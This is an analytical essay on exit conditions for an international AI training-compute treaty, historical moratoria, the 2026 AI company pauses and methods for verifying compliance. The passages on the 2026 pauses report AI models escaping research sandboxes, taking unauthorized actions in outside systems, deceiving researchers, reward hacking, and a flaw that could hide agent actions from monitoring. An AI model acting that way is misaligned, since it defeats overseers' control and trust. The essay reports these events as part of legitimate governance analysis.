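Finke ranks accuracy as the most important test, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. His ranking depends on a scenario in which NATO's members and China have agreed to cap training compute, and the United States leads China by about seven months. He also assumes that some countries outside the agreement could still build frontier models, that little except the loss of reputation deters cheating, and that the governments fear AI about as much as their predecessors feared nuclear war in the 1960s. If they feared it less, Finke expects they would care more about sovereignty and easy verification.

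The reasons behind the grades are more useful than the grades, which are one researcher's judgement, made without a stated scoring method. His text rates the precedent for having no exit condition as low, but his table rates it as medium.

Progress in safety gets the best grade for accuracy, but researchers disagree about what would count as enough. The parties could ask a council of experts to estimate the chance of a catastrophe over, say, 25 years with and without the agreement. Governments might reject the estimate because they were more or less cautious than the council, or because they worried more about unemployment than about rogue AI.

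A council could instead judge narrower achievements, such as AI systems with mathematically proven safety properties, or a capable model whose outputs researchers can fully explain from its internal workings. It could also require a model that resists misuse. Finke cites an experiment in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model answer ten harmful questions, and none got answers to all ten. But when the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If a treaty had used the first trial as its condition, the parties would have loosened the limits because of a safeguard that soon failed.

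A condition based on incidents would be easier to check. Finke notes that one database recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. But several years with few incidents involving today's models would be little evidence of how safe stronger models are. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause an incident deliberately, and a company that wanted them lifted would have a new reason to hide one.

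Another option is to loosen the limits once states have created a joint AI project, which could balance development against safety without commercial rivals. The project would still have to decide when stronger models were safe. If the treaty required a particular country to join, that country could keep the limits in place by refusing.

### Five years, with four months' notice

Finke recommends applying the limits immediately for five years and postponing the hardest question, which is when to relax them. During that time, a new organisation would work out conditions for relaxation covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would then decide whether to accept these conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke models the plan on the ozone treaties, in which research came before limits, but reverses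 the order because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins.

Any party could also withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke bases this figure on how quickly a country outside the agreement could catch up if it had acquired enough chips to train at the limit and had started building a data centre for them. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale centre is 12 months, but one company finished a frontier facility in about four. A party that gave notice at once would therefore be free to respond as the outsider finished building.

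This reasoning holds only for a high compute limit, roughly what one large American data centre contributes to a current frontier training run. Under the 10^24 FLOP cap in the MIRI draft, 1,000 H100 chips could train a model at the limit in less than 12 days. The chips would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices and could fit in an existing building. Finke acknowledges that construction times could shorten and that good monitoring of chips would change his calculation. If no outsider could build frontier AI, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

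### Exit in the MIRI draft and Plan A

The MIRI draft has no end date, but Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for lifting the halt: a research field that has solved alignment problems reliably for years, an expert consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored development project. World leaders could add others, such as a solution to mass unemployment.

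Under the draft, a party could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would also go through a certification meant to show that it could not build dangerous AI afterwards, so leaving the treaty would not free it from the restriction. This requirement makes sense if superintelligence would threaten everyone, but it could stop a cautious government from signing.

Plan A aims to end the pause in 2040 but sets no deadline. The pause could continue indefinitely if researchers had not solved alignment, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Daniel Kokotajlo. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander would wait until 2100 if AIs that people trusted said they needed that long. Governments would then be relying on AI systems to tell them when to lift the limits on AI, so misjudging whether those systems deserved trust could lead governments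 to end the pause at the wrong time.

If either country left, the data centres built since the deal would be destroyed, for example through kill switches held by the rival. Compute would have grown greatly during the pause, and the destruction is meant to return both sides to roughly where they started. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* doubts that a government would go through with this, since it would lose its own new data centres too.

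Plan A also lacks a procedure for deciding when to raise or lower the ceiling. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* cites a scene in which a Chinese company discovers how to make models learn on the job. American regulators want a ban but Chinese regulators do not, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until they agree. One of Plan A's creators replied that even this loose arrangement would improve on the present, and invited better proposals. The objection is still serious, because governments usually sign a treaty to avoid settling each dispute by threats.

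### An outsider buys the chips

Suppose an agreement takes effect on 1 January 2028. Two years later, a country outside it starts building a data centre large enough to train at the limit. The parties find out on 1 March 2030, and the data centre opens on 1 May. If a party gives notice to leave on the day it finds out, its options depend on the exit rule.

| Exit rule | When the party may train above the limit | Outsider's head start |
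|---|---|---|
| No exit clause | When every party consents | No fixed end |
| Five-year term without withdrawal | 1 January 2033 | 32 months |
| Withdrawal with 12 months' notice | 1 March 2031 | 10 months |
| Withdrawal with four months' notice | 1 July 2030 | 2 months |
| Progress in safety | When the research is good enough | Unknown |

The outsider's head start becomes dangerous only when it buys more chips and trains above the limit. Until then, it can only do what the parties already do. A party that left early would replace one new competitor with an unrestricted race among the strongest countries. It would do better to use the notice period to bargain for the other parties to cut off the outsider's chip supply or offer it membership.

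The MIRI draft relies on this kind of pressure. Members of the agreement would already have banned chip exports to outsiders, and could then impose sanctions and finally disrupt the project. Under Plan A, the United States and China would control the supply of new chips, so the purchase should not happen. If it did, the two countries could raise the ceiling the same day if they both agreed.

### Stockpiling before the deadline

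A fixed term gives companies a date to prepare for. Finke accepts that developers who expect the limits to lapse would spend the last years getting ready, and that lobbyists would concentrate on the renewal decision. A company can use its chips to serve customers during the pause, then switch them to training when the limits end. Navies prepared for the end of treaty limits in a similar way, with Britain starting to build two battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the Washington Naval Treaty ended.

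The parties could reduce the problem by raising the limit in steps, as Finke envisages. Suppose a company has 100 times as much compute as it may use for one training run. The company could use all its compute for one run the day after the limit ended, but if the limit instead tripled every year, it would have to wait for the fifth increase.

A worse defect of Finke's five-year term is that the agreement would presumably end if the parties agreed on neither the new conditions nor an extension. A government that wanted to race could therefore end it by rejecting every proposal. The limits should instead continue until the parties vote to change them. A government could still leave with four months' notice, but it would have to announce its decision and give reasons.

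### Who controls the experts

Anyone with a stake in an expert panel's verdict would have reason to pressure it. Many of the people who understand frontier models best work for, or own shares in, the companies that build them, and governments would choose the panel's members. Pressure could also come from people who wanted to keep the limits after they were no longer needed.

The parties could require separate majorities among the American and Chinese members before the panel declared a condition met. A captured group could not loosen the limits alone, but it could still block a justified change. Publishing the panel's evidence would make bias in either direction easier to spot.

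Finke's main safeguard is to have experts propose conditions and governments decide. This protects against a captured panel, but it also lets governments ignore an honest one. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to stop commercial whaling and promised to reconsider by 1990 on scientific advice. In 1994 it accepted a cautious method its scientists had developed for setting catch limits, but it never lifted the ban. Japan left in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day.

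## Earlier moratoria and the AI companies' own pauses

Governments kept the whaling ban long after the date they had set for reviewing it. Other moratoria collapsed within a few years. The Soviet Union was already violating the ban on biological weapons when that treaty took effect. It helps to compare such cases by what people had to stop doing, what persuaded them to stop, what they could do instead, who could have noticed a breach, and how the restriction ended.

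### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues warned him that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment.

In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, that they lacked in nature. The other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. Other work could continue. Nobody had been hurt, and the request had no legal force, but there is no known case of anyone ignoring it. The field was small, and a scientist who broke the moratorium would have gained little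 without publishing the result.

About 140 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975 and replaced the moratorium with precautions that depended on an experiment's risk. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories, and some required weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The scientists kept a few experiments off limits. The next year the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned these principles into rules for the scientists it funded.

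The moratorium lasted seven months and ended before the technique was worth much money. In 1977, when several teams were racing to copy the gene for insulin, researchers in San Francisco used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet approved. They destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved version, but the public learned of the lapse only months later, from a journalist.

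### Nuclear tests

In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific dropped radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Public alarm about fallout grew, and by November 1958 the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing while they negotiated a permanent ban. Each government announced that it would stop, without signing an agreement.

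No one could hide a large explosion in the atmosphere, because the fallout drifted around the world, but a small underground test could pass for an earthquake. Western and Soviet experts had proposed about 180 monitoring posts, but new American data suggested that these would miss more explosions than expected. The negotiators then argued for years over how many inspections each side would allow on its territory.

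At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing, though it would give notice first. France, which had never joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb two months later. In July 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told his weapons scientists to prepare a new series. The first test came on 1 September, days after a public announcement, and more than 50 followed by the end of the year. The United States tested underground two weeks after the first Soviet test but needed until April 1962 to begin a new atmospheric series. Other governments could detect Soviet tests easily, but they had not detected the preparations, and the surprise gave the Soviet Union a lead of several months.

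In July 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom took less than two weeks to agree on a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could agree because they left out underground tests, which they had never agreed how to police. Each side could check compliance with the ban using its own instruments. Fallout declined, but the arms race continued, and the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests underground after 1963 than they had carried out in total before the treaty.

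### Chlorofluorocarbons

Manufacturers once put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) into refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1985, British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light, was thinning severely each spring. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required wealthy countries to freeze their production and consumption of CFCs, then cut them by 20%, and then halve them within about ten years. Developing countries had ten years longer and later received money from a common fund.

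The parties tightened this schedule twice through the adjustment procedure, without writing a new treaty. In 1990 they replaced the halving with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for wealthy countries to 1996. The protocol also required them to stop trading CFCs with countries outside it, so a government that stayed out lost customers. Without that rule, it might have attracted factories leaving the member states.

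DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had resisted strict limits for years. In 1988 it announced that it would stop making the chemicals, which brought in about 2% of its revenue. It could sell the replacements, and a global rule kept cheaper competitors from continuing to sell CFCs.

The protocol also survived a serious breach. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising for several years, although governments were declaring almost no production. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government stepped up enforcement, and emissions fell again.

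### Experiments on dangerous viruses

In gain-of-function experiments, virologists alter a virus to make it more contagious or more deadly, to study how it might evolve. In the summer of 2014, US government laboratories had a run of accidents. One may have exposed dozens of staff to live anthrax, and workers at another site found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That October, the White House stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses.

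The NIH initially halted 21 projects and later exempted ten. The pause did not cover research funded privately or by foreign governments, and the NIH relied on scientists to report what they were doing. In 2016 the agency asked EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, whether its planned work on altered bat coronaviruses in Wuhan fell under the pause. EcoHealth argued that it did not, and the NIH agreed on condition that the researchers stop and report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 the agency said that EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. The result came after the pause, but the NIH had relied on the same kind of self-reporting during it.

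The government lifted the pause in December 2017, after 38 months, and replaced it with a case-by-case review of risks and benefits.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. President Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969, partly because his advisers thought that the weapons were unreliable and that nuclear weapons were enough to deter an attack. The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

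Soviet officials were setting up a secret biological weapons programme while governments were still ratifying the treaty. Much of it ran through Biopreparat, a network of laboratories that appeared to make civilian drugs and vaccines. Its scientists used recombinant DNA to try to make diseases harder to treat. Soviet biologists had attended the Asilomar conference, whose organisers left biological weapons off the agenda.

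In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons plant but could not prove it. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was when Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of its institutes, defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. States later negotiated a system of inspections, which the United States rejected in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets.

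| Case | What stopped | What prompted it | Who could see a breach | Substitute | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA (1974–75) | Two kinds of experiment | Scientists' own fears | Colleagues, once someone published | Other DNA research | Safety rules replaced it after seven months |
| Nuclear tests (1958–61) | All tests by three powers | Fallout | Any government with instruments, except for small underground tests | Little, until the 1963 treaty allowed underground tests | The Soviet Union resumed after 34 months |
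| CFCs (from 1987) | Production and consumption, in steps | Damage to the ozone layer | Scientists sampling the air | Replacement chemicals | Still in force |
| Gain-of-function (2014–17) | New US federal funding for work on three kinds of virus | Laboratory accidents | The funder, if scientists reported honestly | Other research; private or foreign money | Case-by-case review replaced it after 38 months |
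| Biological weapons (from 1975) | Development, production and stockpiling | Doubts about their military value | Almost nobody outside the programme | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Still in force, but the Soviet Union cheated for about 17 years |

Five cases cannot prove a general rule, but the two bans that outsiders could check, on CFCs and on tests in the atmosphere, held up much better than the one they could not check. What came next also mattered. Scientists and officials wrote safety rules before lifting the two research pauses, while the test moratorium had no agreement to replace it, so it ended when one side lost interest.

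A substitute makes a ban easier to accept, but it can defeat the ban's purpose. Replacement chemicals did less damage to the ozone layer than the banned ones. Underground nuclear tests, which the test ban allowed, spared people the fallout but let both sides keep improving their bombs. An AI treaty that capped training runs but not research on algorithms would be closer to the test ban, because developers could keep improving their models.

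### What the companies promised

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each company promised to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. American and Chinese developers thus made the same promise to stop, in the same words. But the companies set their own thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have crossed them, and no one can penalise a company that breaks its promise.

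Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023 to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* paraphrases Anthropic's argument that the world becomes less safe if one company stops while its rivals continue.

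That argument can be right for one careful company, but every company can make it, and if they all do, none of them stops. It is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which make no exception for a company with rivals close behind. For a treaty, the episode matters mainly as evidence that a company's promise to stop even if no other company does is weak, even when the company takes the danger seriously.

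In August, OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model was Critical under its Preparedness Framework, which required the company to slow the model's development until safeguards were ready. OpenAI did so and voluntarily told the US government that the release would be late, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

### The stops of 2026

The companies stopped several kinds of work between July and December. Much of it was reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results. This stage is risky because the model often has tools and can run code. Pre-training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data, comes earlier and costs more.

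| Company | What stopped | How long | Stated reason | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face breach; signs that Astra might be Critical | Smaller-scale work resumed under stricter controls |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | Same | Restarted; some small experimental runs stayed on hold |
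| Anthropic | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own | Ended by 31 August | Its models had entered three organisations' systems | Resumed with new safeguards |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement-learning tasks | Several weeks | Same | Most had resumed by 31 August |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | A research model had reached the internet | Resumed |
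| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | The model did not stay within its authorised scope | GPT-6.2 Astra released on 17 November |
| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks, to January | More time for security and alignment | Still on hold in early December |

OpenAI first stopped research immediately after the Hugging Face breach. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it halted every research run in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then reviewed the work item by item to decide what could safely resume. The new controls brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and OpenAI estimates that monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

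Anthropic at first said it did not need to do the same. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported the company's position that its guardrails already prevented the misbehaviour that might call for such a pause. Twelve days later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks after the incidents it reported on 30 July. Part of that pause probably came before the Axios article.

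The same post describes two earlier stops unrelated to a break-in. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training after a model learned to win rewards without doing its tasks properly. In April, it froze all changes to its training tasks for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of the tasks.

The September pause was the broadest. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models, which the company said hurt its competitive position. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found previously unknown flaws, some of which let them escape and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws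 and resumed training.

The pause was therefore fast and useful, but it worked partly because the engineers had a specific problem to fix, which was that agents could get out. If governments paused AI until researchers had solved alignment, they could not expect the work to be a list of repairs that takes 11 days.

The pause did not stop OpenAI's business either. The company launched two other models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before GPT-6.1 Astra's cancellation became public, around when the pause began, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). Citing The Wall Street Journal, Gangwar adds that GPT-6.1 Astra had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers in tests. OpenAI gave a milder explanation, quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), that the model was not good enough at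 "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done.

On either account, OpenAI gave up a finished product, which is a real cost. It had a successor on sale about seven weeks later.

Anthropic's delay to pre-training is the company pause most relevant to a treaty, because no accident forced it. Amodei announced on 30 November that the run planned for that month would not start before January. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he said he would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by then, and acknowledged that smaller-scale research was continuing. That research will recover some of the lost time. Dozens of engineers have already moved from improving models to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are following.

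Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to help improve later ones. Amodei wants Congress to consider a wait of 60 to 90 days for all companies, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. This suggests that Anthropic thinks it could wait that long if its rivals had to as well.

The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that the US government can also stop the use of a model at short notice. DW reported that the government's order of 12 June covered all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. Officials then worked with the company on the models' safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5 after the government relaxed the controls. The episode lasted less than three weeks.

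### The White House accord

On 29 September, while OpenAI's training was still paused, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The document is one page long. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment.
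2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees both sets of findings.

The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge, though Trump called it "morally binding". None of the four layers specifies when a company must stop training a model or hold back a release. If an auditor discovered that a model kept escaping from its test environment and reported this to the board committee, the company could continue without breaking the accord.

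The accord could still help a later treaty, because a pause would need people inside each company who know what is running and can report on it. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the Super Intelligence Force, announced on 4 October, is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by early February 2027. In early December, Ya Libnan's article found "no new laws, no real enforcement" since Amodei's September essay.

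### Stopping together

The events of 2026 showed that companies can stop large parts of their frontier work within days, keep the rest of the business running, and restart in an orderly way. If a government asked for a two-week pause to investigate an incident, companies would be technically able to comply.

The AI companies' own pauses provide much less evidence about whether rivals would stop together. OpenAI's and Anthropic's summer pauses probably overlapped, but each company was reacting to its own models' intrusions, and neither made its pause depend on the other's. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) said that both companies were slowing some of their work and that "neither is stopping".

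Ya Libnan reports that many staff at both companies think their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones. When he signed *Pacing the Frontier*, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. No company has yet agreed to stop if another one does.

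The pauses were also short. The longest is Anthropic's planned delay of six weeks or more, while the test moratorium lasted almost three years before it collapsed. A company can make up for a few lost weeks by working harder afterwards, but it would lose customers, staff and investors during a pause of several years. Nothing in 2026 tested whether a company would accept those losses.

### How AI differs from the precedents

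Critics of a pause can fairly object that AI is worth far more than anything in the earlier cases. The gain-of-function pause halted 21 projects. DuPont earned about 2% of its revenue from CFCs, while frontier models are almost the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November, according to UA.News, and Bloomberg reports that OpenAI is seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The insulin race of 1977 suggests that much smaller rewards can tempt people to cut corners.

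The objection is strong against voluntary pauses but weaker against treaties. Governments valued nuclear weapons more than any commercial product, yet they gave up testing them in the atmosphere because each side could see what the other did and both could still test elsewhere. DuPont changed its position once it could sell a substitute under rules that also bound its competitors. An AI treaty could likewise let companies keep selling their existing models. OpenAI's sales during its September pause are a small example of how this might work, though investors who paid for rapid progress would want more than continued sales.

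The other half of the objection is that AI work is easy to hide. Air sampling would not detect a training run, and the chips that train a model can also run models for customers. The Biological Weapons Convention is a worrying precedent because equipment that makes vaccines can likewise make anthrax.

The precedents favour limits on large training runs over limits on research into better algorithms. A very large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so it is harder to hide than a fermenter used to make biological weapons, though far less visible than a nuclear explosion. A ban on algorithm research would resemble the biological weapons ban much more closely.

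Even large training runs are currently hard to follow from outside. OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For those 22 days, a rival government relying on the company's public statements would have thought the pause was still in force. METR and Redwood Research had also found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

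## How compliance could be checked

A government bound by a treaty would want better evidence than a rival company's announcements. It would need to establish that the other parties are not hiding any large training runs, are using their declared data centres only for permitted work, and have stopped any research the treaty bans.

Checking a declared data centre is mostly an engineering problem, because inspectors know where the computers are and the owner has agreed to cooperate. Finding a hidden one means searching a whole country, although large sites are easier to spot. Banned research is the hardest to detect, since a few people can do some of it with a single server.

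| Method | What it can detect | How a cheat could evade it | Readiness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and supply-chain tracking | New chips that go missing | Smuggle chips, fake resale papers, or stockpile before the treaty | Could start with manufacturers' records | Perhaps a few per cent on chip prices |
| Satellites, power records and spying | Large hidden sites | Use many small sites | In use today | Low, as agencies already do this work |
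| Inspections on the ground | Undeclared chips and tampering | Move equipment first, or refuse entry | Inspectors know how, but have no right of access | Moderate |
| Limits on data links between chips | Little by themselves, but they slow large training runs | Train with methods that exchange little data | Needs testing | Low, but hampers some permitted work |
| Recording and re-running work | Work that differs from what the owner declared | Use hidden links or hidden chips | Design stage | Target of under 10% of the hardware's cost |
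| Security features inside chips | Forbidden uses or locations | Tamper with the chips | Probably years away | New chip designs |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden projects and banned research | Intimidate staff, or employ very few | Ready | Low |

States would need several of these methods at once. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) finds that states could eventually check large-scale AI work through six largely independent approaches. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The technical approaches still need significant research.

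If each of the six approaches missed half of all violations (an invented rate) and their failures were independent, all six would miss only one violation in 64. But a hidden data centre full of old chips would have no monitoring devices or special security features, so only the three approaches that rely on people would apply. Together, those three would miss one violation in eight.

### Following the chips

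AI chips are easier to track than most dangerous goods because so few companies can make them. Belfield notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that many steps in their production involve only one to three companies, while each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Aaron Scher, the lead author of the MIRI draft, estimates that about three factories make all the processors for AI chips. He calls the number speculative, but if it is roughly right, inspectors could record every new chip as it leaves the factory.

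Under Belfield's proposal, each advanced chip would have a unique number in a registry. Owners would record every transfer, and auditors would pick numbers at random and ask to see the chips. If 1.5% of the registered chips had gone missing, a random check of 200 would detect at least one missing chip about 95% of the time. The check could not detect chips that had never entered the registry, such as those a government bought and hid before the treaty.

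Under Plan A, as Scott Alexander describes it in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, chip factories, their customers and data centres would all have to register and accept inspections, and owners would need permission to resell chips. Alexander guesses that this would raise chip prices by a few per cent. He compares the rules to those for controlled medicines and notes that the Trump administration already requires chipmakers to verify who their customers are.

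Existing US export controls have a poor record. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100.) The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. A treaty should do better, because China would be helping to track the chips instead of benefiting from the smuggling, but a government that wanted to cheat could use the same smugglers.

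### Looking for hidden sites

Scher notes that one H100 uses about as much electricity as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them needs as much as a town. It also needs power lines, transformers and cooling equipment, all of which satellites can photograph. American and Soviet arms treaties from the 1970s onwards allowed each side to watch the other by satellite and forbade interference with this monitoring.

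Satellites are much less useful for detecting small sites in ordinary industrial buildings. Scher would rely instead on domestic laws that require owners to report their chips, backed by police and whistleblowers. But he thinks foreign governments would find it hard to check that the police were really looking.

A government that suspects a violation could demand an inspection at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members this right at any site in another member state, which cannot refuse, but no member has ever used it. Governments may fear the embarrassment of finding nothing, or that the other state will demand access to their bases in return. An AI treaty could require a fixed number of these inspections each year, so that requesting one would no longer imply an accusation.

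Ordinary phones and laptops are a smaller concern for now. Alexander cites Plan A's estimate that a cheat would need to link 5–10% of the world's phones and laptops to train one frontier model, which nobody could do secretly. AI in weapons is harder to check. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) concludes that detailed rules for mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons would face severe political obstacles. Unlike data centres, these weapons move around, and a military will not let a rival examine the software in its drones.

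### What an untracked 1.5% could train

Plan A's forecasters have estimated how many chips would escape tracking. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a summary of the plan, gives a tracking rate of 98.5%. According to a passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, China could secretly obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% confidence) if it began competently diverting chips a year before the deal. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone finds them.

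Suppose the world has 200 million H100-equivalents, roughly what the scenario assumes for the start of 2029. The untracked 1.5% would then be equivalent to 3 million H100 chips. If each performs 10^15 useful operations a second, together they would perform 3 × 10^21 a second, or about 9.5 × 10^28 in a year.

The MIRI draft would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. The untracked chips could do 95,000 times that much computation in a year, so they would pass the limit in less than six minutes. They would need about three and a half hours to match the compute used to train Llama 3.1. If only 0.1% of chips were untracked, the bottom of Plan A's range, they would still pass the limit in under an hour and a half.

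These figures overstate what a cheat could do in practice, because 3 million chips in one place would be impossible to hide, and scattered chips are hard to combine in one training run. But a cheat would need only 32 chips to break the limit in a year. No realistic chip registry could rule that out, so the MIRI limit would depend heavily on finding the people involved.

The same 1.5% would matter less under Plan A, which aims to keep open projects well ahead of any hidden one. If open projects used half of the tracked chips for AI research, they would have about 33 times as many chips as the hidden project. The MIRI draft would allow no large open projects that could stay ahead of a hidden one. But it would also limit new chips, so the total number of chips could be far below 200 million.

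### What declared chips are computing

A chip in a declared data centre may be used to answer customers' questions one day and to train a forbidden model the next, and inspectors can't tell which by looking at it.

The crudest remedy is to slow the connections between groups of chips. During a large training run, these groups have to exchange updates constantly, while a group that only answers questions sends out mostly text. If a model has a trillion parameters and an update takes one byte for each, sending one update over a link limited to 10 megabytes a second would take almost 28 hours. A training run needs many thousands of updates. Developers could get around the limit by compressing the updates or sending them less often. According to Alexander, the largest successful training run on scattered chips has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale. Better methods of training on scattered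 chips would weaken this check, so the treaty might also have to ban research on them.

A stricter approach is to record what the chips do and re-run a sample. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose to record all data that enters or leaves a data centre in the form of hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data. Changing the data changes the code, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the data. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft for MIRI, describes how a full system would use them:

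1. Simple devices on the data centre's cables hash everything that passes. Only the hashes go to the foreign inspectors, and the owner keeps the data.
2. Later, the inspectors choose some of the hashes at random.
3. The owner must put the matching data into a sealed computer room inside the data centre.
4. Each side's own computers repeat the original work, check that they get the same output, and decide whether the treaty allows it.
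5. If the two sides' computers agree, the room releases a short result in a format fixed beforehand.

If the owner cannot produce data that match a hash, it fails the check. If the repeated work gives a different output, the owner may have lied about the original work, or a technical fault may have caused the difference.

Random samples can be small because a large violation involves many separate pieces of work. If inspectors check one piece in 10,000, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 30,000 forbidden pieces. Cankaya argues that this is enough to deter a government that wants to cheat secretly, since it fails if it is caught even once.

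Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of pieces of work a day, which makes false alarms a serious problem. With 5 million checks a day and one fault per million, inspectors would get five false alarms daily, and a party that cheated could blame a real violation on a fault. The parties would have to test the system together beforehand and agree on how to investigate a mismatch.

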